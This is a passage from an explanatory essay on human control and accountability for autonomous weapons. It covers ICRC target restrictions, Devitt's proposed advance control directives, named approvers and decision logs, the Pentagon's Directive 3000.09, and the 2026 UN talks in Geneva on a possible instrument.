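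The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Other objects become military targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but not an hour later when it is back in ordinary service. Under this rule, the commander could send the drones to find tanks but not ordinary trucks carrying soldiers.

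The rule would remove targets whose status changes quickly, but the software could still mistake a truck for a tank. The rule would also let an enemy move ammunition in civilian trucks without fear of these weapons. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. These arguments rest on law and on how easily a target's status can change, and the ICRC's paper does not compare error rates.

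### Advance control directives

Patients can write an advance care directive to tell doctors what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt proposes a military equivalent, the *advance control directive*, in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

The commander would first work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. A simulation can slow down a weapon that acts in milliseconds, or speed up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks, so that people can follow its decisions. The finished directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the commander's tolerance of risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibility for the functions it designed from the commander's responsibility for what he authorised,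 and specify what the system must record.

A directive for the three drones would have to state how long an abort takes and what a drone does if it loses the link. By signing it, the commander would accept the delay in writing. An inquiry would then find it harder to blame the supervisor for the late abort.

A signature does little to establish responsibility if the signer does not understand the document. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information would not be acting autonomously enough to be morally responsible, so a manufacturer that hid bad test results could not transfer responsibility to the commander by obtaining a signature. Devitt also suggests that more senior commanders should understand the directive for every autonomous system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

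Devitt cites extensive evidence that medical care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change and conversations beforehand cannot cover every possibility. In war, an enemy will also deliberately create situations that the commander did not plan for. In Devitt's example, a sensor identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. Devitt replies that machines are easier to plan for than patients, because designers can limit what machines do and patients can change their minds. A directive is therefore more promising for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship than for drones searching a town.

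### Clear responsibility without live oversight

Some people argue that responsibility for a weapon can be clear without anyone watching it, as long as a commander has set good limits and signed for them. Rain Liivoja and colleagues, whom Devitt quotes, write that a device remains under command if it has an adequate connection to an identifiable person who directs its activities and is accountable for them. That person can be far away and can have given the instructions much earlier. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons raised a similar possibility in 2025 when he asked whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target.

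Responsibility might have been clearer without the drone supervisor, because an inquiry would have had to start with the commander. But clear responsibility does not help the people in the truck, who needed someone able to stop the attack. Devitt notes that in 2021 the ICRC called for effective supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

Whether to keep a human supervisor should probably depend on whether she can change the outcome. If her abort command would never arrive in time, removing her loses nothing and prevents unfair blame. If it would arrive in time in half of all cases, she could save lives, so the army should keep her and record that she had no control in the other half.

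### Named approvers and decision logs

Other people make important decisions long before a commander signs a directive. An armed force could require a named person to approve each of them:

| Decision | Who approves it | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| A score of seven makes someone a suspected enemy | The officer who adopts the threshold | Error rates at seven and at other scores |
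| The software is ready for use | The official who accepts the test results | The failures found and the conditions not tested |
| One person supervises three drones over a slow link | The commander | Measured delays and his reasons for accepting them |
| A building stays on the target list | The manager of the list | The date and source of the last check |
| A strike goes ahead | The approving officer | What she saw, for how long, and what she could not check |

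This addresses the problem of many hands. Making somebody personally answerable for the age of each record would have made a difference at Minab. Parts of the system already exist. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires senior officials to approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as some operator-supervised defensive systems. Australia describes several stages of control, from design and testing to the decision to use a weapon, and Devitt reports that it requires an auditable record of decisions. Procurement is an especially useful stage because that is when officials specify how people and machines will interact, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute note on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

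Named approval takes time and may make officials too cautious about useful weapons. It can also repeat the problem of the approval button at a higher level if a general signs for tests he cannot judge. An approver therefore needs the evidence and the authority to refuse as much as an operator does.

A *decision log* can show whether people had the control their jobs implied. The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber crash in Tempe because recordings showed what the car and its operator had done. For the drone strike, investigators would need the software version, the picture on the supervisor's screen, the time she pressed abort and the time the drone received the command. A record of her key presses alone would make it look as if she had made every decision.

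Devitt finds a similar danger in Palantir's marketing of its AI platform for defence. The company advertised a secure digital record of what operators and AI do, but did not publicly explain how users could verify the language model's information. Such a record could prove that an officer approved a strike without showing that she had any way of judging it. Logs also contain military secrets, and an enemy could recover them from a crashed drone. An independent investigator with security clearance could examine them without publishing them. Families should not have to wait for the result, and one advantage of Crootof's proposal for war torts is that they would not have to.

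### What Directive 3000.09 requires

As Horowitz points out, the 2023 directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in or on the loop, though people often claim it does, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that nobody supervises during the attack.

Human judgment can then consist of limits that a commander sets beforehand. The word "appropriate" lets the military treat a missile defence that must react in seconds differently from a planned strike on a building. But the phrase sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of drones per person for an inquiry to apply. It also mentions commanders and operators together without dividing the judgment between them. A weapon might comply because its commander exercised enough judgment, even though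 its operator had no chance to exercise any. That would be acceptable if the commander then took responsibility, but the phrase doesn't guarantee this. The review that the White House ordered in 2026 could change the wording.

### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In early September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument.

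The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text in a transcript on the UN's website (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Other measures to reduce risk depend on people being able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

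An earlier draft that states were discussing in December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By March 2026 the draft also stated that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026). The campaign welcomed this but added that people can only be meaningfully accountable if they have meaningful control. This condition is important because, without it, an army could comply by blaming a powerless operator instead of the machine.

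The final text is weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other countries insisted on changes. The experts removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter for responsibility because the text now contains less about the designers, who make the earliest decisions, and because a commander can't set sensible limits on a weapon whose behaviour he can't predict.

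States also disagree about what the remaining words mean. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate instead referred to "control and human judgment". He said these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a commander who set limits beforehand might comply without anyone watching the attack.

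The parties met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria had argued that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disagreements.

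At the same preparatory meeting, Russia had said that existing law applies fully to these weapons, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines and had sought flexibility on human judgment. China had asked at the September meeting for a mandate everyone could accept.

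The states compromised. Experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports, but the states did not commit themselves to binding rules. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reports that the experts will recommend the instrument's legal status, and that a binding protocol is possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

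Supporters of national rules are right that defensive weapons and planned strikes need different kinds of control, and that a detailed treaty could soon be out of date. But national rules let each army decide how much control is enough, and outsiders often can't see whether it follows them. A binding protocol could set common minimum requirements for testing, record-keeping and limits set in advance, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States might not. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries could pursue a separate treaty elsewhere if the talks failed, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the states with the most advanced weapons would be the least likely to sign it.

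Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not help an officer who approves targets. As critics point out in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the September text leaves out AI that selects targets for people to approve, such as the systems Israel used in Gaza. National rules would still have to give her enough time to review targets, independent information and the right to refuse.
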